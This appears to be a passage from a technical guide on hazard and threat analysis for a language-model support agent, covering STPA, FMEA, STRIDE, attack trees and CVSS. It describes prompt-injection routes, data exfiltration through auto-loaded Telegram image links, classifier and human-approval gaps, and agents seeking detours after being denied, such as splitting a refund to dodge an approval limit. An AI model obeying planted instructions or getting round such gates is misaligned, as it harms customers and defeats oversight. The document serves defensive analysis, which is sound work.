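Kolluri and colleagues report that no attacks on their agent succeeded in tests on simulated websites, where attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. The attacks failed because the design hid all text written by other users from the planning model. The agent didn't need that text for its tasks, which were posting a comment and voting for a post, but the support agent can't do its job without reading the customer's email.

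Classifiers have improved too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower step reviews them. Together, the two steps wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast filter alone missed 6.6 percent of those cases but wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary calls.

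A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports an outside evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the classifier switched on. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and they had tuned the attacks against an older model. An attacker who can keep adapting attacks to the current model may succeed more often, and even at a low success rate, repeated attempts make an eventual success more likely.

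The support agent needs both fixed rules and a classifier. The team can state H-1 and H-2 in terms of owners and amounts, so fixed rules should enforce their constraints. Detecting H-4, a message that contradicts the booking record or the refund terms, requires interpreting the text. A classifier could compare each draft with the record and send doubtful ones to a person. The classifier should be able to stop a message that the fixed rules allow, but never release one that they block.

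### Human approval

The confirmation tier works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of permission prompts, but most of these were probably for harmless commands, so the rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't reading them. It also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

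Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Those factors are less likely to explain why testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

People may also become less careful over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and comments on the code fell by 22 percent. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, though, which would justify more approvals.

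Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files (a few reports had both problems).

Asking users for approval less often may not be a sufficient remedy. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants approved or blocked each action individually. Others chose a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action. The group that set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with about 60 percent in the other group. They had chosen "ask"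 for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that set rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The support agent's gate should settle the cases it can from the booking record and leave the approver those that need judgement. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens organised around the cumulative consequences of an agent's actions. On such a screen, the approver would see a 210-euro refund next to the five smaller ones already paid on the same booking. The company can also measure how well approval works by occasionally adding a wrong refund that can't pay out and counting how often the approver refuses it. That count would be a better basis for an FMEA's detection rating than a guess.

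### New controllers and new unsafe actions

A mitigation adds a controller or gives an existing one a new command, and either change can also cause unsafe states. The team therefore repeats the third and fourth steps of STPA for each addition until every new unsafe action it finds has a constraint.

Blocking a call can change what the model does next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for other ways to proceed after being denied permission. Suppose the company owes a customer 340 euros and the gate escalates the refund to the approver. The model could instead issue two refunds of 170 euros. Both pass the allowlist rule, because each is below 200 euros and together they don't exceed the amount owed, so the approver sees neither. The company loses nothing if the recorded amount is right, but the approver was also there to notice if a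 thief had altered the record. The gate should therefore apply the 200-euro limit to the total refunded on the booking.

Anthropic had to make a similar repair for its coding agent, which could delegate work to other agents. The classifier judges each action against the user's messages, but in the second agent the first agent's instruction takes the place of those messages, so every action the instruction calls for looks authorised. Anthropic added one check when an agent delegates work and another when the results come back.

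The company also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It hides tool results too, because they may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job name in a search or made it up.

Anthropic's system hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the support agent did the same, an attacker could send hundreds of emails designed to trigger blocks. While staff dealt with the handovers, genuine customers might wait more than two days (H-3). The company would need to limit handovers from each sender and put the rest in a separate queue.

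### When to reopen the analysis

Some changes call for a new analysis even if nothing has gone wrong:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The list of commands, and the routes by which data can leave | Add the tool to the control structure, examine the four ways each of its commands can be unsafe, and label its data |
| New model version | Test results for the model and any classifier | Repeat the tests, including those for planted instructions |
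| New data source | Who can put text into the context, and whose data it contains | Check the formula for the data leak and assign new labels |
| New rule in the gate | The model's usual way of finishing a task | Look for detours and for runs that can no longer end |

An agent can discover tools through MCP at runtime, so a new tool may appear without anyone on the team deciding to add it. The gate should block every tool the team has not analysed.

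The fixed rules still hold with a new model version, as long as all calls pass through the gate. Measurements of models and classifiers become outdated much faster. Anthropic notes in its comparison with OpenAI's coding agent that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer a week earlier, which could change the results.

The approver's workload can also change without any new software. If a strike triples the number of refund requests, the screen and the procedure stay the same, but the approver has a third of the time for each request. The team should write down how many requests one person can properly read in a day and reopen the analysis when the queue exceeds that number.

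## Threat modelling with data-flow diagrams, attack trees and CVSS scores

To exploit the support agent, an attacker has to get text into the model's input, make the model act on it and, for data theft, get the data out. In threat modelling, the team traces such routes through a diagram of the software and ranks them to decide which to close first.

### The data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the team's control, processes act on data, data stores keep it, and flows carry it between the others. For the support agent, the customer is an external entity, the search, the gate and the mail tool are processes, and the booking records and logs are data stores. The arrows show where data goes, whereas those in a control structure show what controls what.

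The team then draws trust boundaries around the parts of the system that trust each other. Any data that crosses a boundary needs a check. Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* includes such a diagram for an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. The diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 flows and eight trust boundaries.

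Analysts usually don't examine what happens inside a boundary, which is risky when a language model reads the data. The support agent's booking records are inside the company's boundary, but they include notes that customers wrote. The team should therefore mark the note fields as untrusted, even though it trusts the database.

The team also has to decide how to draw the model, because the usual version of the method has a separate list of threats for each kind of element. The list for a process is the longest. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran the model on their own machines and drew it as a process. If they had rented it over a network, they would have drawn it as an external entity and looked mainly at two threats, somebody impersonating the model and nobody being able to prove what it did. Many teams rent their model, and those that follow this convention would not ask whether somebody could tamper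 with its behaviour. Drawing a rented model as a process is safer, because the company acts on the model's output either way.

### STRIDE applied to the support agent

STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst takes each element of the data-flow diagram and considers the kinds that apply to it. An attacker can spoof an external entity, and the entity can deny its own actions. An attacker can alter, read or block a data flow or a data store, and may also erase evidence of actions held in a data store. All six kinds apply to a process.

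| Category | Threat to the support agent | Unsafe state |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A thief forges the "from" line of another customer's email address | H-1 |
| Tampering | A customer's email contains a false notice about refunds | H-2 |
| Repudiation | A customer denies receiving a refund, no log shows the payment, and the company pays again | H-2 |
| Information disclosure | A thief copies the logs of past runs | None of the five, but loss L-2 |
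| Denial of service | Thousands of long emails use up the month's budget for the model | H-3 |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer's text makes the model search all bookings with the company's login | H-1 |

Considering repudiation raises the question of whether the company could prove a payment, which nobody had asked when using the control structure or the FMEA worksheet. The table here also has a row for the stolen logs, which were easy to miss in the control diagram.

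Nagaraja and Bahsi class prompt injection as tampering and find it in two places, in the flow from the user to the web application and in the model itself. They suggest an input filter for the first and further training of the model for the second, and note that these jobs often belong to teams that work separately. One could also class prompt injection as elevation of privilege, since it lets a customer with no authority use the operator's, but the label matters little as long as the analyst writes the threat down.

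The healthcare analysis assumes that the model's outputs are trustworthy, so it leaves out invented medical facts. STRIDE doesn't require this assumption, but its six categories all describe things somebody does to a system, so an accidental error by the model doesn't fit easily into any of them.

### Catalogues of known attacks

STRIDE's categories are broad, so analysts consult catalogues for particular attacks. OWASP, a community project on application security, publishes a list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. The 2025 edition covers prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain vulnerabilities, data poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store documents for search), misinformation and unbounded consumption. In December 2025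 OWASP added a top ten for agentic applications. ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, is a continually updated knowledge base of attacks on AI systems.

Nagaraja and Bahsi found ATLAS counterparts for seven of the ten entries in an earlier OWASP list. The three without one were insecure output handling, overreliance and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its task needs. Excessive agency is probably the most useful of the ten entries for the support agent, whose search accepts any name. The earlier list also had entries for model theft and insecure plugins, which the 2025 list no longer names, so a team should record which edition it used.

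A team can't judge from a catalogue how much an attack matters in its own application. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They want an analysis to establish where an attack enters, which trust boundary fails and what authority the model has at that moment.

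### MATRA

An attack tree connects the catalogue entries to the application. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, described the technique in a 1999 article. The attacker's goal is at the top, and each level below breaks it into smaller steps. The attacker needs to complete only one step in some groups and every step in others.

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, build a risk assessment for agents around such trees. Their method has four stages:

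1. System analysis. The team draws the data-flow diagram and lists the assets, such as databases and passwords.
2. Impact assessment. The team selects the attackers and accidents that are realistic for this system. For each asset, the people responsible rate the harm to the business as low, moderate or high if the asset loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each serious combination becomes an impact scenario, such as "customer data stolen from the database".
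3. Attack trees. Each scenario is the top of a tree. Below it are the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve, then techniques from the catalogues, and finally vectors, which are the places where a technique would work in this particular application.
4. Risk quantification. The team rates the likelihood of each vector from two things, whether the attacker has the skill for it and how likely it is to get past the existing controls.

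The likelihoods then combine by a simple rule. Within an objective, the team takes the highest, because an attacker will use the easiest vector. Across objectives, it takes the lowest, because the attacker needs all of them:

- likelihood of scenario = lowest, over all objectives, of (highest likelihood of any vector for that objective)

Multiplying this by the impact, with low, moderate and high counting as 1, 2 and 3, gives a risk between 1 and 9.

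### Customer data theft in OpenClaw

Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on the personal agent OpenClaw. They imagined a developer who runs an online booking platform alone and lets OpenClaw answer customer email, run commands on his computer and query the live database. He gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. They identified seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of them with a high impact.

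In one scenario, a malicious customer with little technical skill sends an email whose attachment contains hidden instructions. The agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. The attacker has two objectives, to mislead the model and to get the data out. The second has several vectors, because the agent can upload the data with a command, email it, or write a Telegram message with an image whose web address contains the data. Telegram loads such images automatically, so nobody has to click.

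Running the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, stops the upload but not the email or the image, because OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox.

| Configuration | Mislead the model | Get the data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, list of permitted email recipients, and removal of suspicious web addresses from messages | High | Low | 3 |

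Under this rule, the sandbox achieves nothing, because closing one vector doesn't lower the highest likelihood while another is equally open. The first objective's likelihood stays high throughout because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails, so the whole reduction has to come from the second objective.

The fall to 3 is harder to accept because the attacker is a customer, and the agent's job includes writing back to customers. The list of permitted recipients has to include everybody who writes in, or the agent can't answer new customers. But then the agent can send the stolen records to the attacker as a reply. The support agent has the same problem, so limiting send_mail to the sender's address did not prevent the data leak.

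The tree also has no objective for reaching the data. In the earlier formula for the data leak, "mislead the model" corresponds roughly to untrusted text in the context (U) and "get the data out" to an open outward channel (E), but no objective corresponds to other people's private data (P). A team using MATRA for the support agent should add a third objective, "read another customer's booking". Restricting search to the sender's bookings would then make that objective unlikely and lower the risk to 3, even if the other two objectives remained easy to achieve.

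A high-impact scenario also can't score below 3, because the lowest likelihood counts as 1 and a high impact as 3. Two more scenarios in the study scored 3 after treatment, so the three can't be ranked by score to find which is now the safest.

### A database error without an attacker

Van hamme and colleagues include accidents in the same framework. In their example, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment program tries to refund completed bookings.

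This scenario also has two objectives, although nobody is pursuing them. The model has to make the mistake, and the mistake has to change the database. The likelihood is moderate for the first and high for the second, so the scenario's overall likelihood is moderate and its risk is 6. If the agent's database login is read-only, the second likelihood becomes low and the risk falls to 3. The sandbox would not reduce this risk, because the agent needs access to the database to do its work.

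But an agent with a read-only login can't make the database change the developer had asked for. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest holding each change until a person confirms it. That would keep the agent's ability to make changes, provided the person could see how many bookings the command would cancel.

The starting score of 6 depends on two choices, one that raises it and one that lowers it. The study's impact table rates accidental damage to the database as moderate, but the scenario uses the highest rating for any cause, which is the high rating for an attack. With a moderate impact, the risk would be 4 before the read-only login and 2 after it. The study's matrix combines a moderate and a high rating into a high one, but for accidents the likelihood is capped at the moderate chance that the model makes a mistake. Without the cap, the likelihood would be high. With both changes, the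 score would be a high likelihood times a moderate impact, which is also 6.

A third scenario involves the same database but needs different controls. An attacker plants an instruction on a web page that makes the agent run a query so large that the booking platform stops responding. Time limits, a check of each query's expected resource use before it runs, and a cap on connections lower the risk from 9 to 3. A read-only login would not help, because the harmful query only reads data.

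### What the highest-and-lowest rule hides

Taking the highest likelihood ignores how many vectors there are. In a hypothetical case with ten independent vectors, each with a 30 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries them all has about a 97 percent chance that at least one works, but the rule treats the objective as if it had a single vector. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and advise teams to also consider the total number of open vectors.

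The rule can also overestimate an attack's chance of success. If the attacker has to achieve two independent objectives with a 50 percent chance each, both succeed 25 percent of the time, but the rule takes the lower of the two chances, which is still 50 percent. The two errors won't reliably cancel out, so the scores are better for spotting an open vector than for estimating how often an attack will succeed.

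The ratings are expert judgements, and a tree contains only the attacks that the analyst knows about or the catalogues list. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but add that the tree makes a gap easy to locate. When somebody discovers a new way to send data out, the team can find every scenario with that objective and rate it again. The researchers have tried the method on only one design, with a single agent, and it doesn't cover privacy problems other than security breaches.

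### CVSS scores for a healthcare assistant

A team can use existing ratings instead of asking experts to estimate likelihood. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and public databases contain scores for many thousands of known flaws. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) used these scores to rate whole attack paths in the healthcare assistant they had studied earlier.

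The analysis covers three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patients' records, and blocking access to the records. Each goal has an attack-defence tree, which is an attack tree with possible defences attached to the steps they make harder. A path through the tree has preconditions, such as control of a doctor's account, and an execution step, such as sending the model a harmful prompt.

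For each step, they look for a known flaw that resembles it and take over its ratings on four factors. The exploitability of the step is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

with these weights from version 3.1 of CVSS:

| Factor | What it measures | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to get | Internet 0.85, neighbouring network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
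| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else has to do something | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |

A higher E means an easier attack. The steps combine much as in MATRA. The path takes the highest E among alternatives and the lowest among steps that are all necessary. Before this calculation, the execution step takes on the attack complexity that most of the preconditions have, on the assumption that an attacker who got in by an easy and reliable route will probably find the next step easier too.

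Nagaraja and Bahsi score impact only at the top of the tree, where they give each goal a high impact on one security property and none on the other two. Interfering with medical procedures, for example, affects integrity. Each goal's impact score is therefore 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The final score is the sum of this and the path's E, rounded up to one decimal place.

For prompt injection, the attacker first needs control over what reaches the model. There are five ways to get it:

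- taking over a user's computer (E = 3.89)
- taking over a user's account (2.84)
- being a malicious user (2.84)
- intercepting the connection (2.22)
- stealing an access key (2.07)

The highest exploitability is 3.89, the most the formula allows. Four of the five have low complexity, so the injection keeps low complexity and also comes to 3.89. The path therefore has the same exploitability and a score of 7.5, which CVSS labels "high".

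### Four sets of defences

A defence changes one or more of the four factors. Multi-factor login, for instance, raises the privileges an attacker needs to take over an account from low to high, and E falls from 2.84 to 1.23. Nagaraja and Bahsi also give each defence a cost level, from 1 (a small configuration change by one engineer) to 4 (a programme across the organisation with lasting work for its staff). For prompt injection, they compare four sets:

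| Defences | E of the ways in | E of the injection | E of the path | Score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up and separate the text that reaches the model | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways in and have a person approve important actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

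In the comparison, human approval has the highest cost level, but it does not lower the score any further once all five ways in are protected, because they are then as hard for an attacker as the injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see it as a useful safeguard for actions with serious consequences.

The support agent couldn't use the second or fourth set, since anybody can email the company. The score for this way in stays at 3.89 however much the company spends on logins and encryption. Only defences against the injection itself would lower it, and the numbers for those defences are the least well supported.

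Cleaning up the text, for example by standardising unusual characters, raises attack complexity from low to high, which cuts E by 43 percent. E falls by the same amount whether the filter stops nearly every attack or fails against attackers who adapt, as most of the defences tested by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did. Adding a second filter does not reduce E further, because complexity has only two levels.

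Human approval has the same problem. It counts as user interaction and cuts E by 27 percent, even if the approvers miss most dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did.

Nagaraja and Bahsi leave alarms, logs and regular key replacement out of their scoring because these don't make a single attempt harder. That is consistent with what CVSS measures, but an alarm matters a great deal against an attacker who needs many attempts. Their comparison of defences also holds the impact fixed. Limiting a search to the sender's bookings would take away what the attacker wanted without making the injection any harder, so the score would improve only if the team recorded the limit as extra complexity or a higher privilege requirement.

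### How a tie lowers the score

A flaw in the complexity adjustment can make a system look safer than it is. When as many preconditions have low complexity as high, Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the execution step as high complexity and call this conservative. But high complexity has the smaller weight, so the rule lowers the estimated risk, whereas a conservative assumption would normally raise it.

Their own example of a treatment shows the effect. An attacker has two ways in, both with low complexity. The execution step works over the internet, with low complexity, low privileges and no user interaction, so the formula gives that step an E of about 2.84. The team then hardens only one of the ways in, which creates a tie. The execution step's complexity therefore becomes high and its E falls to about 1.62, although nobody has added a defence to that step. With an impact of 3.60, the score drops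 from 6.5 to 5.3 if the ways in are not the limiting factor.

Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that a foothold that is harder to gain usually leaves the attacker in a less favourable position. This may be true of someone who takes the hardened route, but an attacker would choose the unchanged route instead. Their rule for alternatives assumes this choice. In another worked example, they describe a split of one low and one high as "tie-free" and again continue with high.

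The false refund notice might reach the support agent in two ways, through an email or a note on an old booking. If the team cleaned up the notes, the tie rule would lower the notice's score, even though a customer could still send it by email.

A majority can cause the same problem as a tie. If there are three ways in and the team hardens two, the execution step is rated high complexity although the third way is still easy. Finding another way in can also lower the score. If the only known way has low complexity and the team finds a second with high complexity, the tie makes the step look harder even though the attacker has gained an option.

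A better rule would score each way in separately, using its own complexity for the execution step, and then take the highest result:

- E of path = highest, over all ways in, of (the lower of E of that way in and E of the execution step with that way's complexity)

In the example with two ways in, this leaves the path unchanged as long as the second way stays open. All five rows of the table for prompt injection also stay the same, so the flaw did not distort those published results. The flaw would matter to a team that applied the method to its own system and compared repairs that closed only some of the ways in.

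### CVSS as a shared scale

Before any defences are applied, 13 of the 15 paths in the healthcare study score exactly 7.5. Poisoning the model's training and overloading it with tasks receive the same score. Nagaraja and Bahsi say this is because most of the paths start from the internet, need no special conditions or access, and have a high impact on a single property. They cite a finding by Bahar and Wazan that CVSS barely distinguishes between individual attacks on language models. They hoped that scoring whole paths would help, but it mostly didn't for the system without defences. They advise using the scores to compare defences, together with the attack trees, which show that equal scores can have quite different causes.

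Nagaraja and Bahsi also note that CVSS 3.1 has no factor for attacks that run up the bill for a model, for agents that call each other in endless loops, or for leaks between customers who share a model. Analysts have to score these with the four existing factors, which pushes different attacks towards the same score. Nagaraja and Bahsi derived their own ratings where no similar flaw had an official one. They expect version 4.0 to distinguish better between attack paths because it describes the conditions for an attack in more detail, but they have not tested this.

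The impact rating is just as coarse. If the support agent's team rated the false refund notice as a high impact on integrity, a wrong payment of 190 euros would score 7.5, the same as interference with a patient's treatment. A low impact rating would lower the score to 5.3. CVSS has optional factors for how important an asset is to its owner. If a team skips them, very different failures can share a score, as they can with the risk priority number.

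In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) rated a large set of threats to language-model systems with both CVSS and OWASP's risk rating method. The OWASP method scores 12 factors from 0 to 9, including the attacker's skill and motive, which CVSS does not score. Six threats were rated "critical" under the OWASP method and none under CVSS. Under either method, many of the jailbreaks received the same severity. Moia and colleagues describe their ratings as interpretations that can serve as references, not as exact measurements.

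Two teams can also disagree while using the same scale. For two threats that reach the model through an indirect prompt, Moia and colleagues assumed that the attack is complex and requires a user to act first, which gives an exploitability of 1.6. Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed neither and arrived at 3.89. With an impact of 3.60, the lower exploitability would give a score of 5.3 and the higher one 7.5. Both teams may be right, because they had different systems in mind, but a reader couldn't tell that from the final scores alone.

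There is still a good case for using CVSS. Security teams already rank their other work with it, so a prompt injection can go on the same list as an outdated web server. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that a risk estimate without such a body of real vulnerability data would be vague, and that a common method helps security, software and machine-learning staff who otherwise lack a shared vocabulary. CVSS also shows the reasons for each score, so anybody who compares the two ratings of indirect prompts can see that they differ on complexity and user interaction, and can check both for a given application. The support agent reads every email without waiting for a person to open it, so user interaction should be set to "no". To rate complexity, the team would have to send the model some false refund notices and see how often it acts on them.

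## Using language models to draft the analysis

The tables in an STPA grow quickly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, because each action can be unsafe in four ways and each unsafe action can have four kinds of scenario. By the same count, the support agent's 15 unsafe control actions could need 60 scenarios, which somebody would have to write and then revise whenever the software changes.

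Most software teams never start a hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the hours and paperwork involved and the need for safety expertise that developers often lack. In interview studies they cite, developers also say they want incentives and support from their managers before they take on such work.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* compared the effort directly. In the experiment, 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They found more distinct software safety requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but STPA took longer. Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA saves time may hold for trained analysts, but most software developers would be beginners like these students.

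FMEA also takes a lot of staff time. In a six-month hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. They dropped seven of the other 11 because the participants had no time.

### A draft for under two dollars

A language model can fill in such tables in minutes. Hong and colleagues argue that this could make hazard analysis routine even for applications that look harmless, if people check the important steps. Their position paper illustrates the approach with one example and doesn't test the drafts against an expert's analysis.

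The example is the assistant that recommends hiking trails. The researchers took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through a modified STPA:

1. The model listed 20 stakeholders, including indirect ones such as local businesses.
2. It suggested what each stakeholder values and turned the values into 145 losses.
3. It listed 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses, in a few minutes and for under two dollars.
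4. It merged similar hazards into 50, while a person decided how fine the distinctions should be.
5. It proposed 10 to 15 possible controls for each hazard. The researchers pursued three of the hazards and adopted, changed or combined the proposals.
6. It examined a command in the new control structure for ways it could be unsafe and for the reasons why.

The last step led the researchers to correct their plan for monitoring the assistant. The plan included a dashboard, but nothing ensured that anybody would look at it regularly or keep looking after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false ones, and a monthly check-in with the operator.

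They also say they would not have thought of some hazards themselves, such as the assistant recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Other entries are weaker. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution, and Leveson and Thomas advise against naming solutions so early. The list of 50 hazards is also at least five times as long as they suggest.

The low price covers only the drafting. Reading 1,159 hazards at one minute each takes about 19 hours. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they leave people to judge severity and relevance and decide what to focus on. They also warn that developers without safety training may produce a superficial analysis with such a tool.

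Raeisdanaei and colleagues give the model less to do. People write the losses, the hazards and the control structure, and the model drafts the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios from them. In a test on Leveson and Thomas's aircraft brake example, reviewers judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. In two earlier studies they cite, about half or fewer of a model's outputs were correct.

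The reviewers also accepted 49 of 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful, which is harder to believe because 22 of the scenarios were not about wheel brakes. They concerned other systems in the handbook, whose hazards had been included in the prompt. One described a satellite communication error that stops the collection of scientific data. The handbook is also public, so the wheel-brake example may have been in the model's training data.

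### One slot for every action

A model that has to list every unsafe control action may stop early or skip a type. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that prevents this. The model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. An ordinary program then creates one slot for each combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. Each unsafe control action then gets a slot for a constraint.

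Automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording and unverified safety standards. If they find errors, the tool blocks the PDF and email versions of the report unless an engineer writes down a reason for releasing them.

The researchers tried models from five vendors on an emergency brake for cars, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. The averages per system were:

| Model | Unsafe control actions | Constraints | Control actions implied |
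|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 35 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 59 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91 | 80 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 98 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 177 | 46 |

The last column is the second divided by four, since each control action gets four slots. The second column appears to count slots marked "not applicable", which would explain why there are fewer constraints. The tool recorded an entry in every slot for all five models. Even so, one draft was four times as long as another for the same systems, because each model had drawn its own control structure. If a model leaves issue_refund out of the support agent's diagram, the program creates no slots for that action and the table still looks complete.

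A filled cell shows only that the tool produced an entry for that combination. The entry may be wrong, and the cell may need more than one. For the support agent, "the model gives send_mail" is unsafe when the email contains another customer's booking (H-1) and also when it promises a discount that doesn't exist (H-4), so a table with one entry per cell would leave out one of these cases.

An entry of "not applicable" can also be misleading. DeepSeek's answers were cut off in eight slots, and the tool recorded these as not applicable. It logs such cases so a team can find and rerun them. A model may also fill slots that don't apply. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself, it found an unsafe control action for all 156 slots. Some of these may be filler, since a quarter of the support agent's cells don't apply, as its commands have no duration.

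A model can split one action into several, so the longest draft isn't necessarily the best. The tool's output also lacks loss scenarios, so the team still has to work out how a false refund notice or an incomplete summary could cause an unsafe action.

### The tool's analysis of itself

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own tool. Its controllers include the model, the automatic checks and the engineer on duty. The hazards they found included unlogged calls to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. They derived eight governance principles from such findings, such as that the tool must record which model version it used. Another 21 principles cover how the tool should write an analysis, such as that it should not invent standards.

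The researchers then had models analyse the tool's description and searched the output for each principle's keywords. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 writing principles and all eight governance principles. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, covered 12 writing principles and three governance principles. The researchers conclude that a strong model can recover the principles from the tool's design alone, and that the model's ability is the limiting factor.

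The experiment supports neither conclusion well. All four models had the full set of principles in their instructions, and several principles spell out the unsafe control action to report. The stronger pair also wrote 380 unsafe control actions and the weaker pair only 96, so a keyword search had more text to match in the stronger pair's output. The weaker pair covered six of the eight governance principles when the researchers removed all the rules, and all eight when they kept the rules but described the same tool at greater length. The run without rules is better evidence that these hazards follow from the design, although three such runs averaged only 4.7 principles.

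In an exploratory run, coverage of the eight governance principles rose with the strength of the rules and reached all eight only with the full set. This pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison with the randomness of the models' output set as low as the providers allowed. With five sets of rules, from none to the full set, coverage was 6, 2, 3, 2 and 3 principles. They report this and no longer use coverage to measure how well the rules work.

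The keyword search's results are uncertain. As a cross-check, GPT-4o judged which principles appeared in the same drafts. Its agreement with the search was 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the drafts written without rules, GPT-4o found all 21 writing principles and the search found 13. No safety engineers have scored the drafts independently, so it is unclear which count is more accurate.

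There is better evidence that the writing principles change what a model produces. The researchers wrote 20 requests meant to provoke particular mistakes, such as citing a made-up standard or dropping one of the four types, and graded the answers from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The average was 1.03 without rules, 1.05 with a general set of principles for a helpful and harmless assistant, and 1.85 with the 21 writing principles. Adding the governance principles made no measurable difference. The researchers did not use these requests when writing the rules, but they wrote both the rules and the grading scale. The score therefore measures how closely the answers follow their idea of a good analysis, not whether the answers contain the right hazards.

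### FMEA drafts and expert worksheets

Studies of FMEA have compared models' work with experts' work more directly. These studies cover other engineered systems, mainly medical equipment and cars, so their figures may not apply to a language-model application.

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four language models to look for new failure modes in a web tool that plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the tool twice, and one of those analyses listed 290 failure modes. The team rejected 44 of the models' 190 suggestions as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes. Three had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold from an earlier study. In all three, staff skipped a check or nobody was clearly responsible for it.

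The experts rated the 79 failure modes without looking at the models' ratings:

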